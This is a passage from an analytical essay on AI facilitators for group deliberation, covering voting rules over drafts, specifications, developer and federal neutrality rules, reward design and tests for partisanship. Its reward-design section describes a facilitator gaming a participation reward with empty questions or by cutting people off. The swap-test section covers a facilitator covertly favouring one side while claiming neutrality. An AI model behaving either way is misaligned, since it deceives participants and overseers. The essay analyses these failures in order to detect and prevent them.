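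C does not win at any value of α. For C to win, the program has to count the lone member as more than one person. If it multiplies his scores by w before adding up everyone's scores, the totals are 36 + w for A, 28 + 5w for B and 16 + 8w for C. B wins when w is between 2 and 4, and C wins when w is above 4. Moving from B to C lowers the score of each of the other four members by three points and raises his by three, so C wins only if he counts for more than the other four combined.

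Each of these rules involves a judgement about what the panel owes its members:

- Rankings ignore how strongly anyone feels. It makes no difference whether the lone member mildly prefers C or thinks A will close his shop.
- The sum counts strength of feeling, but lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for one.
- The product gives great weight to very low scores, so a draft that one person hates needs a lot of enthusiasm from everyone else.
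- The worst-off rule takes no account of numbers. B would still beat A if there were forty people in the majority instead of four.
- A multiplier requires someone to decide who gets it and how large it should be.

Even so, all of these formulas can be impartial. The first four would treat the members the same way if they swapped opinions. So would a multiplier for whoever is outnumbered, but not a multiplier for shopkeepers. A low score doesn't show that someone is weak, so the worst-off rule would protect the lone member even if he owned the biggest shop on the street. None of the formulas can determine whether the majority deserves to win.

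Under rules that use scores, exaggeration also helps or hurts a member in ways that are hard to foresee. Suppose the lone member writes so angrily that the program lowers his score for B from 5 to 2. Under the worst-off rule, C now wins, which he prefers to B. Under the product rule, B falls to 4,802 and A wins, which is the result he wanted least. With rankings, his anger changes nothing, because he still prefers C to B and B to A. That is a good reason to use rankings when the parties distrust each other, but rankings ignore how much is at stake for each of them.

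When Bakker and colleagues compared rules from this family in real groups, they found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the lowest member's agreement, possibly because their 16 drafts were too similar for the choice of rule to matter. If so, the range of drafts deserves as much attention as the voting rule. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tries to avoid depending on a fixed set of drafts by applying the rule while the model is still writing. Its search methods look for wording that serves the least satisfied participant, and it tests them on discussions from the Habermas Machine's data.

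### When the model misreads someone

Even a fair rule fails if the scores are wrong. Suppose the lone member writes, "Yeah, great, close it, who needs customers", and the model takes the sarcasm as support, predicting a 6 for draft A instead of a 1. A then wins under every rule in the table. A multiplier makes the mistake worse, because the extra weight meant to help him counts towards the draft he opposes. With w set at 3, B would beat A by 43 to 39 on the right scores, but with the mistaken score A gets 54.

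These errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally. A model may be less accurate for people who normally write in non-standard English or in another language. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models made prejudiced judgements about people based on their dialect. That study tested stereotypes, not predictions of who would agree with a statement, but a model that misjudges people by their dialect could plausibly misjudge what they want. The tenant who argues in a second language would then have one vote, like the city's planner, but the program would predict hers less accurately.

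In an experiment, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions when generating the group statement, without telling the group. Those members were more likely to disagree with the statement. A person whose opinion the model misreads is in a similar position, except that nobody knows it has happened.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a way to check whether models that predict votes are less accurate for some groups than others. Researchers group people by self-identified race or ethnicity, then compare each person's predicted vote with their reported vote and each group's predicted vote share with its reported share. Both comparisons are necessary because individual errors can cancel out within a group. If a model makes half the tenants look more hostile than they are and the other half more content, it can get the average right while misrepresenting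 nearly all of them. The same check would work for statements if participants ranked a sample of the drafts themselves.

The Habermas Machine partly protects people from being misread, because they rank the shortlist themselves and can object in their critiques. But they can rank only the drafts that survived the simulated election. A facilitator could also show each person the ranking it predicted for them and let them correct it before the election. This would take the tenant a minute and remove much of the risk of misreading, provided the drafts are in a language she reads easily.

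Some newer systems rely on predictions even more. In *Habermolt* (2026), each person is represented by an AI agent. Each agent reads everyone's opinions, writes a draft if an important position seems to be missing, and ranks all the drafts. The Schulze method then picks the winner from these rankings. Because drafting no longer depends on one central model, the lone member's agent could add the weekend trial if nobody else had. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), AI stand-ins for a party's lawmakers comment on a joint statement over several rounds, and a mediator model revises it. The paper measures how well the result represents each lawmaker and each faction in the party.

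Agreement between AI agents standing in for people is weak evidence that the people themselves would agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the error described in its title. The task involved reasoning, not politics, but a convener who used agents to save participants' time would have to allow for the same error. For example, an agent representing tenants might accept an offer that the tenants would have turned down.

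### A veto for minorities

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze method is the wrong tool for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Minorities gained extra weight in the Habermas Machine on average, but a particular minority might gain nothing. The researchers want a guarantee that holds in every discussion.

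The rule comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who proposed in the early 1980s that a group's power to block an option should grow with its size. A coalition of 30% of the participants can block a draft if every member prefers the same set of more than 70% of the drafts to it. One member of a panel of five is 20% of the group, so they can block a draft only if they prefer more than 80% of the drafts to it.

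With 16 drafts, the panel could do this by hand. Each member in turn strikes out the three remaining drafts they like least, and the last draft left becomes the statement. The lone member can always keep out the three drafts he likes least. The other four have twelve strikes between them, so if those four rank the drafts alike, the winner will be one of their four favourites.

How much this helps him depends on which drafts are available. If the pool contains only A, B and C, he prefers two thirds of the drafts to A. That is less than the 80% he needs to block A, so A still wins. The same happens if the 16 drafts include four versions of A that the majority likes best, since he can block only three. Whoever controls the model that writes the drafts can therefore largely determine how useful the veto is. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable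 to the voters, so in the redevelopment talks both sides would need a say in choosing it.

However, the veto rule blocks some results that the Schulze method allows. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the group prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze method selects it, because adding near-copies of a draft doesn't change the result. Under the veto rule, even a small minority can block it, because its members prefer the other 99.

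A version proposed for large groups picks people at random and has each one strike out a single draft. The number of drafts needed doesn't grow with the population, but the formula requires more than 10,000 to come within ten percentage points of the full guarantee with 95% confidence. No human could find their least favourite among that many, so a model would have to predict most of the choices, and the veto would be only as reliable as those predictions. Fewer drafts may be enough in ordinary cases, since the formula has to cover the worst case.

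In simulations, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did poorly by this standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but much less so when they were not properly tuned to the population. ChatGPT generated both the opinions and the draft statements, so these simulations test the mathematics more than they provide evidence about people.

### Several statements instead of one

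A facilitator can also produce several statements instead of choosing a single winner. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a process that turns people's written opinions into a short list of statements meant to represent different views in proportion to how common they are. In one trial, the process condensed the opinions of 100 people into five statements.

One standard for such lists, called justified representation, comes from the study of elections with several winners. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent about 20 people. So if 20 people would all approve of the same possible statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. This prevents the majority from filling all five places with versions of its own view while ignoring a minority of 20 people who agree with each other.

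This standard gives little protection to very small minorities. If the panel of five publishes two statements, only a group of at least three members is guaranteed anything. The lone member gets a guarantee only when there are five statements, which is enough for each member to write their own. Proportional lists make more sense for a city-wide consultation, in which a fifth of the residents might be tenants.

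A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), built a working system called PROSE, which needs only some text about each person and a limit on the total length of the statements. PROSE uses GPT-4o both to write statements and to predict who would support them. Writing a good statement for a particular group was the harder task, so PROSE generates many candidates and keeps the one with the most predicted support.

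A list is fairer to minorities than a single statement, but it leaves more work for the council. Five statements may describe the disagreement accurately without containing anything the whole group could support. A list suits a council that wants to know what residents think, but not two parties who must sign the same agreement on 100 units.

### Criticisms of AI-drafted agreement

Some critics doubt that the Habermas Machine finds agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the machine's results fit two explanations. Participants may have considered each other's views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the program may have found wording acceptable enough to everyone. High ratings for the statement can't show which happened. The objection is fair. Participants' own positions did converge, which clever wording alone would not obviously cause, but people reported no change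 in their views in 60% of rounds, so many of them probably approved the statement without changing their minds.

Tessler and colleagues offer a partial answer. They write that a statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreements. For the panel, such a statement could record the four-to-one split and list what all five members accept about deliveries. A council could use it safely as long as it made the disagreement plain.

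*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did no better, and sometimes worse, at attracting support from both of two opposed groups. It used four datasets from Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. Very vague statements also made people who already agreed less enthusiastic. These results make the worry about wording less serious, because a facilitator would gain little by blurring the difference between a weekend trial and a permanent closure, at least if people read the text before voting.

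Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the researchers did not track whether people came to respect or trust those they disagreed with. He thinks much of the value of deliberation lies in the friction that the program removes. He also fears that people who see an AI's statements as neutral will examine them less critically. The researchers concede that private mediation may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. In surveys, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure, but neither result shows that they came to respect each other. Trust matters more for the city and the tenants than for strangers who will never meet again, because the tenants will need the city to carry out the repairs.

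The researchers named the program after Habermas because he held that agreement would emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a critic named Volpe objects that Habermas did not argue for organising deliberation around reaching consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández argues that the program overemphasises agreement, confines people to private exchanges with a machine, and limits their part to writing opinions and rating texts. He adds that the participants had no control over the agenda, because an AI wrote most of the questions and the developers removed those likely to provoke offensive remarks.

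The last point matters most for unequal parties, because a rule for combining opinions can't restore a topic that the question left out. The researchers recommend using the program as part of a larger process that selects a balanced group of participants, and they note that citizens' assemblies also hear from experts.

Another option is to have people, rather than a model, write the statements. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that the software on Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, searches participants' own statements for those with support across opposing groups. But each participant votes on only a small fraction of the statements, so the software still has to estimate how they would have voted on the rest.

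## Writing the chosen stance into instructions and training

A convener that has chosen a stance still has to put it into text that a model can follow. "Be fair to everyone" is too vague, because it is compatible with any of the first four degrees of intervention. "Make sure quieter voices are heard" is only slightly better.

A usable specification states who authorised the stance, which imbalances count, what observable sign triggers help, which actions the facilitator can take, how far it can go, what it discloses, who can object, and when it has to stop. The table has two short samples for the redevelopment talks. As in the 2025 family mediation standards, "shall" marks a binding rule, "should" marks a rule the facilitator can depart from only for a strong reason, which it must record, and "may" marks an optional action.

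| | Neutral facilitator | Equalising facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The city and the tenants' association have both signed these rules. Neither may change them alone. | The same. The extra help shall lapse after three months unless both sign again. |
| Imbalances that count | Language and disability. | Language, disability, and the lack of a lawyer or an engineer. |
| Trigger | Nobody from one side has written in the last ten messages, or someone asks for a translation or an explanation. | The same, or one side has no lawyer or engineer and the other side has one. |
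| Actions | The facilitator shall translate on request. It should invite a silent side to speak. It may explain a document if it sends the explanation to both sides. | The same. A separate assistant shall also help the side without experts turn its complaints into a costed proposal. The facilitator should ask the other side for the figures behind its estimates. |
| Ceiling | The facilitator shall not suggest how to divide the 100 units or advise either side what to demand. | The same ban covers the assistant, which may spend up to three hours a week on drafting. Summaries shall give neither side extra space. |
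| Disclosure | The facilitator shall present these rules at the start and publish a log of its invitations. | The same. It shall also tell both sides who is getting extra help, of what kind and why, but not what they discuss in private. |
| Objections | Either side may object to any message. A reviewer whom both sides chose shall answer within two days. | The same. Extra help shall continue while the reviewer considers an objection to it. |
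| Stopping | The facilitator shall pause the talks and call the reviewer if anyone reports a threat or either side withdraws its consent. | The same. Extra help shall end once the side has its own experts. |

Neither sample has the facilitator correct for the tenants' weak fallback. The facilitator can't easily check what the tenants would do without a deal, and to offset a bad fallback during the talks it would have to press for a larger share for them, which is the fifth degree. The equalising sample goes no further than the third degree.

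The city's signature matters more in the equalising version because it is harder to object that an unelected program is interfering with an elected council's authority when the council has agreed to the extra help. The council can also let the help lapse after three months. It might refuse to sign, but it would have to do so openly.

The rule on objections determines who gains from delay. If an objection suspended the extra help, the city's lawyer could object every Monday and the tenants would never get any. If the help continues during the review, the tenants gain when the review is slow. The two-day limit keeps either advantage small.

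### Where the samples leave the model discretion

The neutral sample leaves many choices to the facilitator. When the tenants go quiet, it can call on the tenant who knows which repairs failed or the one who wants to settle and go home. When it explains the city's budget, it has to decide which lines to cover. Sending both sides the same explanation doesn't help if it skips the line the tenants should have asked about.

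The riskiest words in the equalising sample are "costed proposal". A leaking roof can be patched, partly repaired or replaced, and each option has a price. If the assistant costs only the replacement, at 50 units, it has practically set the tenants' demand, even though the next row bans it from advising them what to ask for. The specification could require the assistant to price at least three options and let the tenants choose.

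Models also tend to intervene wherever their instructions allow it. Tsirmpas and colleagues found that models favoured positive reinforcement, such as encouragement, where human facilitators mostly saw no need for it. In 36 cases, most of the models agreed with each other and no human agreed with them. A clause such as "may encourage constructive contributions" could therefore lead to frequent praise, probably more of it for the planner's measured paragraphs than for a tenant's anger. A second model checking the first might not catch this, since the models share the tendency.

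Designers can keep discretion visible by making the model name the clause behind each decision. After every participant's message, the facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* writes a short record of its reasons for the timing, whether it will speak, any message it will send, and the rules it relied on. The platform stores this record even when the facilitator says nothing, so a reviewer could look up the reason it gave for not inviting a tenant who had been silent for 15 minutes to speak. The cited rule may not have caused the decision, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. But a log with many decisions that cite "may" clauses and always favour the same side would be worth investigating.

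### Triggers based on behaviour, situation and identity

A trigger can depend on what people do in the session, on the situation they are in, or on who they are.

The trigger "no turn in ten messages" is based on behaviour the facilitator can see in the transcript. It applies equally to the city's lawyer and a tenant, and it stops applying when the person speaks. Its weakness is that it can miss a powerless person who speaks often and flag a powerful one who chooses to stay quiet.

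"No lawyer present" is a trigger based on the parties' situation. It comes closer to measuring actual power, and the other side can check it. But the model can't detect it from the transcript, so somebody has to enter it at the start and update it if the tenants find a lawyer halfway through. A convener also has to decide how much detail to record, such as whether a volunteer who isn't a lawyer studied law for a year, or whether a retired builder may know more about roofs than the city's engineer.

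A trigger based on identity helps people because they are tenants, immigrants or women. A serious argument for it comes from the Albuquerque small claims study, in which minority claimants did worse in mediation even after the researchers controlled for differences between cases. A minority claimant who spoke up and had the same paperwork as everyone else would have set off neither of the other triggers.

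Group membership is still the trigger that most easily becomes partisan. People remain in a group after their disadvantage ends, so the help has no natural stopping point. The group also often coincides with a side. In the redevelopment talks, "help the tenants" and "help the people who want the money spent on repairs" refer to the same people, and no transcript could show which of the two the facilitator was doing. Someone has to choose which groups to list, a political decision the parties may disagree about as much as they do about the budget. A model that isn't told who belongs to a group may guess from names or dialect, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

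The most important reason to base the trigger on behaviour or situation is that the facilitator must then help whichever side meets the condition. If the city's lawyer falls ill and the tenants have found one, a facilitator following the equalising sample gives the city the drafting help, which it would never do under a rule that names the tenants.

A convener can write a clause that singles out a party by identity while appearing to describe a situation, for example by offering help to "any party that rents its home". So before approving a clause, whoever signs it should ask whether they would still want it if the other side met the condition. Identity is more useful for checking a facilitator's work than for triggering clauses. If an evaluator finds that a facilitator's summaries serve immigrants worse, the developer can change how the facilitator summarises everybody, as researchers studying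 European Parliament debates did for speaking order.

### Telling both sides about the extra help

Hardly any direct evidence shows whether people trust an AI facilitator less, or accept its help less readily, once they know it is helping one side more. Experimenters usually disclose that an AI will take part, which is different from disclosing that it will help one side more. In the GUIDE experiments, participants learned beforehand that an AI facilitator would join them, and the facilitator had instructions never to pass itself off as human.

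Those experiments suggest that people notice unequal attention even when no one tells them about it. Some participants complained of bias, and one thought the facilitator should have "targeted all participants for follow up instead of just one or two". In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, some people disliked knowing that others were getting different private messages. If the city's planner is going to notice the extra help, the facilitator should probably tell him the reason first.

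But disclosure could hurt the people it is supposed to help. Seniors in the Korean experiments ignored messages that they took to be the AI's own, and the city might likewise dismiss a well-drafted proposal as the software's work. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving one side the same help in every group. Some groups would be told nothing, some would be told about the help, and some would also be told the reason for it. The experiment should measure both sides' trust and how much the other side concedes, because people can trust a process and still discount what comes out of it.

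The case for disclosure holds whatever the result, because without disclosure neither side has agreed to the process it is in. In a March 2026 post about its rules for models, OpenAI makes the related argument that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question whether that treatment is fair.

### What the model's developer allows

A convener's specification adds to whatever behavior the developer has already trained into the model. The published rules that matter most here are OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and both start from something close to neutrality.

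OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. When it released the February 2025 version, OpenAI described a "chain of command" that puts its own instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's. By default, a model should avoid steering users with an agenda, but developers and users can override most of the guidelines. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules. The same list includes a ban on facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

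According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a developer may give the model a specialised role but may not present it as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. This is close to the distinction between a declared equaliser and hidden partisanship. A vendor could build the equalising sample if it disclosed the role, but would break the rules by giving the tenants the same help under the label "neutral facilitator". That version of the Model Spec also forbade steering people by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives, so an undeclared minority-first summary would be hard to defend. OpenAI has revised the document substantially over the years, so a vendor would need to check the current text.

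*Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. It covers the mainline models that anyone can use, but Anthropic says some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a purpose-built facilitator might follow somewhat different rules.

Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's aim that Claude should treat competing political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic similarly asks for comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses. These standards concern a person who asks a chatbot about politics. On the panel of five, equal depth for each viewpoint would give the lone member's objection as much room as the other four members' case. A model that applied these standards when summarizing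 the panel's discussion would therefore be at the fourth degree of intervention, even though its developer and convener both thought of it as neutral.

Drafting help fits the standard better, as long as the city would get equally good analysis in the same situation. The two companies' rules mostly determine what a convener has to say openly and how much it has to spell out because the model's default is different. Neither set of rules settles whether an imbalance should be corrected.

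### What the American government requires

The United States has gone further and made ideological neutrality a condition for selling language models to the federal government. President Trump's July 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

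The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should apply this in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in December 2025. The guidance covers any language model that an agency buys, for any purpose. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the guidance for them too. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents and a way for users to report biased outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, and for any filters or instructions that a reseller has added to someone else's model. OMB notes that public-facing models may need more documentation. A vendor that sold a facilitator to a federal housing agency should therefore expect officials to ask for the facilitator's specification. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

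Departments have put the order into effect in different ways. The Pentagon sent its buyers a memo on 20 October 2026 which, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports, calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language that they can adapt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has softened its wording twice:

- Its June 2026 draft kept the principles but dropped DEI as the example, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).
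- The final clause no longer contains the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", and the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty.

The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation from existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies.

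A declared equaliser would probably comply with the order if it resembles the sample. Helping whoever lacks a lawyer isn't obviously a partisan or ideological judgment. Even if an official thought it was, both sides would have read the rule before they started, which fits the order's exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the end user. The tenants and the city's negotiators would both have to count as end users, since a rule that only the purchasing office can see would be hidden from one of them. No exception would cover a hidden equaliser. A facilitator that gave extra help by ethnicity or sex would be much more likely to violate the order, because it comes close to the order's own example.

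None of this is certain, because the key terms are vague. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its coalition partners objected to a draft of the GSA clause. They argued that undefined standards of neutrality let the government decide who complies, and that an administration could use this to put political pressure on developers. The final clause has fewer undefined principles, but the government can still test for "other factors" of its own choosing, so an official who disliked a facilitator for helping tenants could plausibly choose a factor that counts against it.

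The order doesn't bind cities, but a vendor that sells to both cities and federal agencies may build one product for all of them. It would then have a commercial reason to leave out an equalising option, even a lawful one.

### A reward for equal participation

Developers can also train a stance into the model instead of relying on a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out many messages, a scoring rule called the reward rates the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A natural reward for a facilitator that should draw in quiet people is

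R = Q − λG

where Q is the quality of the discussion from 0 to 1, G is the Gini coefficient of how many messages each person wrote, and λ sets how heavily inequality counts.

Suppose the city's planner and two tenants are discussing the roofs, and the second tenant has said little. With invented but reasonable quality scores and λ at 1, the reward looks like this:

| What the facilitator does | Messages (planner, first tenant, second tenant) | Q | G | R |
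|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 8, 2 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Asks the second tenant which repairs failed last winter | 10, 8, 3 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Asks her "Do you agree?" six times | 10, 8, 8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The six pointless questions earn the highest reward, even though they annoy everybody and each gets only a "yes", while the good question gets a long, useful answer. A model trained this way would learn to ask questions that produce empty turns. It could also lower G by cutting people off, and cutting off the first tenant, who is the association's best speaker, would work as well as cutting off the planner.

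In this example, the useful question scores higher overall if λ is below about 0.88. But a developer can't know the safe value in advance, because it depends on how well the quality score detects a pointless exchange.

The penalty also depends on how equality is defined. Counted by side, the discussion was balanced from the start, with ten messages from the city and ten from the tenants. The six empty turns changed the count to ten from the city and sixteen from the tenants, yet the reward went up.

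Counting words instead of messages would reward rambling. Counting only messages that add something new is better, but another model usually has to judge what is new, and the facilitator may learn to draw out whatever that model scores highly. Rewarding the facilitator for giving people chances to speak, rather than for what they say, is more robust. The facilitator would get the full reward once it had given each person a clear, relevant invitation, whether or not they took it up, and nothing for asking again. This also suits people who have good reasons to stay quiet.

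The GUIDE experiments include a small human example of the same problem. In one task, participants could earn two dollars for "high-quality" engagement, which in practice meant sending at least six messages of more than five words each. A message like "Yes, I agree with you completely" would count. Only about one participant in five qualified, so people evidently didn't try very hard to exploit the rule. A training process that tries thousands of variations would be much more likely to find such a loophole.

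### Rewarding satisfaction, or votes

Training on participants' ratings of the discussion would not reliably avoid these problems, because people can feel included even when participation is no more equal than before, as in the charity experiment. A model trained on such ratings would learn to do whatever makes people feel included. It could thank people by name and mention each of them in the recap, which is much easier than getting the planner to answer a tenant's question.

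In the GUIDE experiments, people rated the session after they had learned the result, so a high score could mean that the facilitator was good or that the person was happy with the deal. Ratings also depend on what people expected. Tenants who are used to being ignored may give five out of five to a meeting in which somebody wrote down what they said. The average rating would also be high if most participants were on the winning side.

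Surveys are still useful for detecting problems. If the weaker side's sense of safety drops sharply, as the juniors' did when an AI secretly relayed their messages, something has gone wrong. Survey scores are a more reliable warning if nobody has trained the model to raise them.

Votes reward flattery less than other kinds of feedback do, because people vote on a rule and its consequences. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example. Groups of four people played an investment game in which they started with unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund. The researchers trained an AI to pay out the fund in a way that would win the votes of simulated players, which imitated real ones. Real groups then played under both the AI's rule and rules designed by humans, and most people voted for the AI's. The AI's rule reduced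 the initial inequality in wealth and gave little back to players who had contributed only a small part of what they had.

So an AI can arrive at an equalising rule without being told to equalise. But when the game was unequal, one player started out richer than the other three, so most players stood to gain from redistribution. A facilitator trained on the votes of panels like the one discussing the shopping street would learn to please the four people in the majority.

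### GUIDE: learning rules from recorded discussions

The GUIDE system, from October 2026, instead leaves the underlying model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, unchanged and improves only its instructions, a rulebook based on recorded discussions. In the best-performing version, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the rulebook.

The researchers first recruited 432 people in groups of three. Each group did three tasks with an AI facilitator that followed a prompt written for that task: they discussed a contested policy, agreed on a charity, and bargained over real money. The researchers kept the transcripts along with the results and the participants' ratings. Starting from an empty rulebook, the system then repeated a cycle:

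1. The model reads a batch of discussions and draws lessons about what helped and what didn't.
2. In a separate step, the model adds, edits, merges or deletes individual rules.
3. At selected moments in discussions set aside for this purpose, the facilitator decides what it would do under the old rulebook and under the new one.
4. A different Gemini model acts as judge and picks the better of the two without knowing which is which. The researchers had adjusted its criteria until it agreed well with human annotators.
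5. Each rule that the facilitator cited gets credit or blame, and the lessons from failures go into the next round.

The final rulebook has 53 rules. On held-out discussions, the judge preferred its decisions to those of the hand-written prompts 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of the improvement came from specifying more exactly when to use familiar techniques. Under these rules, the facilitator stays silent while people are exchanging messages quickly or when one participant has just asked another a question. It asks one person one focused question, and it prefers questions to numerical templates that might anchor the group. This last rule is sensible because some facilitators turn a passing number into a serious proposal.

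The researchers then tested the rulebook with 462 new people. The facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than in the earlier study, and reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. People felt slightly more comfortable speaking, but no more heard. Psychological safety, the main measure, rose from 4.62 to 4.67, just short of statistical significance. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings for comfort and friction. The researchers read this as a sign of fairness, though it shows only that members reported similar feelings. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so other differences may have contributed to the results.

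Results did not change significantly, although the proportion of bargaining groups whose recorded shares added up to the money available fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. The researchers also found that the rulebook sometimes accepts a quick consensus that the judge would have questioned. On the panel of five, accepting it would favor the majority. Because the judge assessed one moment at a time, it could approve ten silences in a row without accounting for their combined effect on someone waiting to be asked.

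The bargaining task is the closest GUIDE came to unequal power. Players A and B could share $9 if they left out C, A and C could share $7, B and C could share $5, and all three together could share $10. Including C added only $1 to what A and B could get by themselves. No three-way split was stable, because the shares would have had to total at least $10.50 to keep every pair from doing better alone. The researchers counted the task as a success if some coalition formed and its members' shares added up, even if C got nothing. They did not measure C's share, so the system had no incentive to learn to protect C.

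A convener who wanted an equalising version would have to change the judge's criteria, because they determine the stance in this kind of training. The judge's agreement with human annotators shows only that its judgements match their idea of good facilitation. If the annotators value a calm discussion, the rulebook will favour calm, which isn't always in the interest of people with a grievance. For the redevelopment talks, both sides could approve the criteria and help choose the annotators. The criteria could penalise giving more help than the specification allows as well as failing to give help it requires.

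The format makes such oversight easier than ordinary training would. The city and the tenants could read 53 rules in an evening and strike out the ones they object to, which they could not do with a model's weights. They would find it harder to predict how the remaining rules would work together.

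## Testing a facilitator for hidden partisanship

The city and the tenants can't tell from a facilitator's rules whether it follows them. It might give the tenants more help than the rules allow, or favour whichever side sounds more like its training text. Hidden partisanship means favouring a party because of who it is or what it believes, while claiming to be neutral or to make only a declared correction. A single session rarely exposes it, because almost any one decision could have a good reason. Testers need to know how the same facilitator would have treated the parties if they had traded places.

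### The swap test

In a swap test, a tester runs the same discussion twice, exchanging the parties' identities or positions the second time, and compares how the facilitator treats them. The simplest version uses a fixed transcript that stops at a chosen moment, such as when one side has gone quiet. In the first run, the side without a lawyer wants roof repairs and the side with a lawyer wants new streets. In the second, they swap positions. Everything else stays the same, including who spoke first, and the tester records what the facilitator does next.

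| What to compare | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | How soon and how often the facilitator asks each side to speak | An empty "anything to add?" counts as much as a good question |
| Help | Messages, words or hours of drafting | More help may be worse help |
| Tone | Ratings of warmth, hedging and scrutiny by people who don't know which side is which | Raters may prefer the way officials write |
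| Space in summaries | Words for each position, and whether a reader can work out the position from them | Equal length can hide a missing argument |
| Final decisions | What each side gets, over many complete sessions | A fixed transcript has no ending, so this needs live or simulated participants |

Tone is particularly hard to score fairly. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Puschmann and three co-authors, 2026) used a language model to classify 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers mostly wrote civilly, rationally and constructively. Other users engaged with each other more, and showed more humour, negative emotion and incivility. A quality score that rewarded only civility would probably rate the city's planner above the tenants, and a facilitator that favoured him might then appear to be responding to better contributions.

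Exchanging names is easy, but exchanging positions takes more care because the arguments for closing a street don't correspond one-to-one with the arguments against it. The tester can write both cases at the same length and ask supporters of each side whether the two cases are equally strong. The tester can also keep the arguments the same and change only who makes them.

### Separating correction from partisanship

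A declared equaliser will fail a crude swap test, since it treats the weaker side differently on purpose. A simple regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result, can separate this correction from partisanship:

treatment = a + b(weaker) + c(identity) + e(weaker × identity)

"Treatment" can be any of the measures above, such as the number of help messages a party receives in a session. "Weaker" is 1 for the weaker party and 0 for the stronger one. In this example, "Identity" is 1 for a progressive party and 0 for a conservative one. The term a is what a stronger conservative party gets, b is the extra help for being weaker, c is the extra help for being progressive, and e is any further help for being both.

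| Type of facilitator | b | c and e |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Near zero | Both near zero |
| Declared equaliser | Inside its stated range | Both near zero |
| Hidden partisan | Any value | At least one away from zero |

Suppose a facilitator sends these numbers of help messages per session, on average:

| | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1 | 4 |
| Progressive | 3 | 6 |

Being weaker adds three messages for either kind of party, so b is 3. Being progressive adds two, whether the party is weaker or not, so c is 2. With the starting value of 1, these add up to the six messages weaker progressives receive, so e is 0. The correction is within its limit if the specification allows up to three extra messages, but the facilitator is also partisan.

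People in the room would struggle to notice this partisanship. When the conservatives are weaker, they get four messages to the progressives' three, which looks like mild help for the weaker side. When the progressives are weaker, they get six to the conservatives' one, which looks like a more generous version of the same policy.

A facilitator can also be partisan when c is zero. Suppose stronger parties on both sides get one message each, weaker conservatives get two and weaker progressives get six. Weaker parties still get three extra messages on average, and stronger parties are treated alike whatever their politics, so a tester who checked only those figures would approve the facilitator. But b is 1 and e is 4, so most of the correction is available only to progressives.

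Before the test, everyone must agree on a numerical limit for "near zero", such as half a message per session, and the whole range of plausible values for c and e should fall within it. Otherwise a vendor could pass by running so few sessions that no difference reaches statistical significance. The tester should also name the main measure in advance, because with five measures and several kinds of identity, a few coefficients will look suspicious by chance.

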